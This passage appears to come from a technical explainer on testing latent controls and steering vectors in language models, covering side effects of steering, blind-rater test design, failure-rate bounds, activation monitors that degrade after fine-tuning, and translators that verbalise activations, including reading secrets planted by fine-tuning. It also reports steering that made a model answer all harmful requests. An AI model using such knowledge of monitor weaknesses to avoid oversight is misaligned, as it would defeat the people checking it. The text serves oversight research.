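With $\sigma = 1$, a dimension at the active-units threshold of 0.01 can therefore carry at most 0.005 nats. Clapham and colleagues trained 180 image autoencoders, 96 of which had a clear split between active and collapsed dimensions. In those 96, the entropy measure and the active-units rule disagreed on fewer than 1 per cent of dimensions, so collapsed dimensions are easy to identify in models like these.

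But good results on all four measures don't show that $z$ has a particular meaning. A bit that records a review's sentiment can score the same on them as a bit that records its length.

A collapsed dimension can also contain more information than it appears to. A classifier that used only the active dimensions of an identifiable VAE correctly named the category of toys in photographs 63.8 per cent of the time. Adding the collapsed dimensions, rescaled to magnify their tiny variations, raised this to 96.7 per cent, while adding random noise instead gave 61.2 per cent. The encoder had received the category as an input but not the camera angle, yet its collapsed dimensions also held some information about the angle.

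This information was present only in the encoder's means. When Clapham and colleagues used sampled values of $z$, which a decoder receives in training, noise hid it. Such a dimension probably wouldn't work as a control, but it could still cause concept leakage for anyone who stores or shares the means. Their experiments covered only images, so text models may behave differently.

### A test procedure for a latent control

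To find out what a setting means, a tester has to look at what the model writes. The tester should first write down the intended change and the qualities that should stay the same, and then proceed as follows:

1. Fix the input and vary $z$. Generate several texts at each setting, since two texts from the same setting also differ by chance.
2. Reuse one value of $z$ on many inputs of several kinds. Analogical consistency within one family of problems isn't enough.
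3. Show raters pairs of texts from different settings, without revealing the settings or the purpose of the control. Ask them to name the difference in their own words.
4. Score the texts on a long list of qualities that should not change.
5. Repeat the first four steps on unfamiliar inputs, especially those that favour the opposite of the requested quality.
6. Repeat everything after further training.

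Raters should not be told what a control is for, because people who know it is meant for politeness will look for politeness. If most blind raters independently describe the change as "more certain" instead of "more polite", the label is wrong, even if a classifier also finds the texts more polite. Some of the pairs they compare should contain two texts from the same setting, to show how often raters name the intended quality when the control hasn't moved.

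The fourth step needs a longer list of behaviours than most testers would think of. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time, at five strengths. Another language model scored about 128,000 answers from each model on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 points for random directions.

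These side effects were hard to predict from the vectors. On one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot capture this asymmetry, and it explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. A single pattern, from terse answers to elaborate ones, accounted for about 64 per cent. A tester should therefore always measure length and detail, but these measurements are not enough, because about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed that pattern.

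Side effects can also be beneficial. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports 990 changes in safety scores, of which 515 were harmful and 343 beneficial, so testers should record the direction of each change as well as its size.

The choice of test inputs can also hide a side effect. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a steering vector meant to stop a model from agreeing too readily with users. The vector also reduced agreement with correct statements, which a test using only false statements would have missed. A comparable test of a politeness control would include messages that call for a blunt answer, such as a warning about a gas leak.

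### Why retraining calls for another test

The best evidence on retraining comes from classifiers that read a model's activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained such classifiers to detect harmful requests, personal information and similar things, then froze the classifiers and updated the models. Fine-tuning reduced how often a classifier ranked a positive example above a negative one by at least five percentage points in 43 to 54 per cent of cases. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, caused a drop that large in only 1 to 3 per cent. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast.

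The information had usually moved rather than disappeared. In a smaller set of cases, Duan fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones without using labels, and this repaired all 111 classifiers that needed it. A similar map might also repair a steering vector, though Duan tested only classifiers.

Steering vectors can keep part of their effect when applied to another version of the same model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors that improved mathematical reasoning in an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B also helped the base model, but gave only 28 per cent of the gain that the base model got from its own vectors. These experiments did not test latent controls, so an overseer should treat earlier test results as out of date after the decoder is trained further.

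### How much do 300 clean trials show?

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent trials and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that probability to 5 per cent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. A bound of 1 per cent may be fine for the tone of film reviews, but a medical service that answers 100,000 questions a day could still fail on 1,000 of them.

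The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a tester generates ten texts from each of 30 inputs. If the control always works or fails on all ten texts from an input together, the 300 texts count as only 30 trials, and the bound is about 9.5 per cent.

Even with 300 independent trials, the result applies only to inputs like those tested. If 2 per cent of real requests are of a kind the tester left out, and the control always fails on them, the overall failure rate could be close to 3 per cent. The calculation also assumes that raters catch every failure. If they miss one in five at random, the upper bound on the true failure rate rises from 1 to about 1.2 per cent.

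### Putting a vector into words

Another approach is to train a language model to describe the vector. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, did this for activations, using a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the translator:

1. They put an instruction, such as to imagine being a pirate, before an ordinary question, and recorded the original model's activations.
2. Another language model wrote questions and answers about the assistant's behaviour, such as how it would speak.
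3. They inserted the activations into the copy and trained it to give those answers.

For some of the 16,732 training examples, they left out the activations at the instruction, so the translator couldn't simply read the instruction back.

In one test, the original model had a hidden instruction to play one of 25 scientists. The translator received activations from the user's messages and answered a question about the scientist's most famous discovery. GPT-4 then used those answers to guess the scientist, and was right 18.7 percentage points more often than when it read the whole conversation instead.

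The translator can also be used for steering, with the goal stated as a question and answer. If $h$ stands for the activations, $q$ for a question such as whether the model is biased, and $a$ for the desired answer, "no", the gradient

$$\nabla_h \log p(a \mid h, q)$$

gives the direction in which to change $h$ to make that answer likelier. In practice, Pan and colleagues used this signal to adjust the original model's weights, so the result was a fine-tuned model rather than a setting that an overseer could turn up or down.

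They tested this on pairs of sentences, one of which contained a stereotype. The method reduced the share of pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence from 64.3 to 60.9 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no overall preference. Prompting the model to be unbiased raised the share to 67.9 per cent. The method had much larger effects when they steered the model towards malicious roles. The steered model gave harmful answers to all 30 harmful requests and to 87 per cent of 30 harmless ones, while the unsteered model gave none.

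This way of steering has the same weakness as Bing and Shao's classifier inversion. Training changes the model until the translator gives the desired answer, but the model's behaviour may not change to match. An overseer who steers by a stated sentence still has to test the model's output.

### Newer translators

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used far more varied training data. Its roughly one million examples included a task in which the translator predicts the text before or after a passage from that passage's activations. The paper then tested the translators on models that had learned secrets through fine-tuning, without retraining them on those models. When a model had been trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the translator named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.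 The translators often guessed wrongly, and their training hadn't taught them to express uncertainty.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for known answers. One copy of a model turns an activation into a short English description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards a close match between the original activation and the reconstruction. The system resembles a VAE in which $z$ is a few paragraphs of English, and a KL penalty helps keep the wording readable.

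An overseer can steer the model by editing those paragraphs. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse. They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the edit succeeded about half the time, though some of the endings were odd. A person can read such an edit before anyone applies it, which is impossible with an ordinary steering vector.

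### Who checks the translator?

A translator may produce a fluent description from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) repeated a test in which the LatentQA translator answers factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, from a model's activations. The translator scored 64 per cent on average, the same as an ordinary copy of the model that saw only the input text. This test therefore can't show that the translator reads anything beyond the input.

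They then taught a model facts about invented people with invented attributes. The translator, which had not learned those facts, got none of them right. In the reverse experiment, the translator had learned similar facts but the model had not. The translator should have found nothing in the activations, yet it gave the "correct" attributes 12 to 45 per cent of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues' results on secret words partly answer this concern, since neither the input text nor the translator's training supplied the secret. On their own version of the invented-people test, with real attributes assigned at random, accuracy reached about 14 per cent for open models, compared with about 5 per cent without training. The translator does read some information from the activations, but too little for an overseer to rely on a single answer. Its failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence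 that the concept is absent because, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out, activations can contain a concept that the translator can't put into words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

Natural language autoencoders have a built-in check, since the description must be good enough to reconstruct the activation. But Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that passing this check shows only that the description identifies the activation. A library's shelf mark also identifies a book without describing its contents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves found a substantial rate of false claims about the input text in the descriptions, and this rate stayed roughly constant during training.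 Removing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative. In a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, the replacement noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test missed most cases of a topic that the activations were known to contain. Even so, a good reconstruction score is poor evidence for any particular claim.

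In Dingeto's small artificial experiments, the two networks also developed private codes, in which false wording helped the second network recover the activation. An independently trained second network mostly couldn't use these codes, so swapping one in is a useful check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their models, where paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction.

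Newer versions reduce the errors but don't eliminate them. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) train the description to fit a range of possible activations instead of a single one, which limits the growth of false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also reduce false claims, but find that long training can make the descriptions worse at some auditing tasks.

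An overseer knows which setting of a latent control produced each text, so a more direct check is to ask blind raters how the texts differ. If a translator describes a setting as "polite" but the raters keep writing "longer", the overseer should believe the raters, because they are judging the text that users will read.
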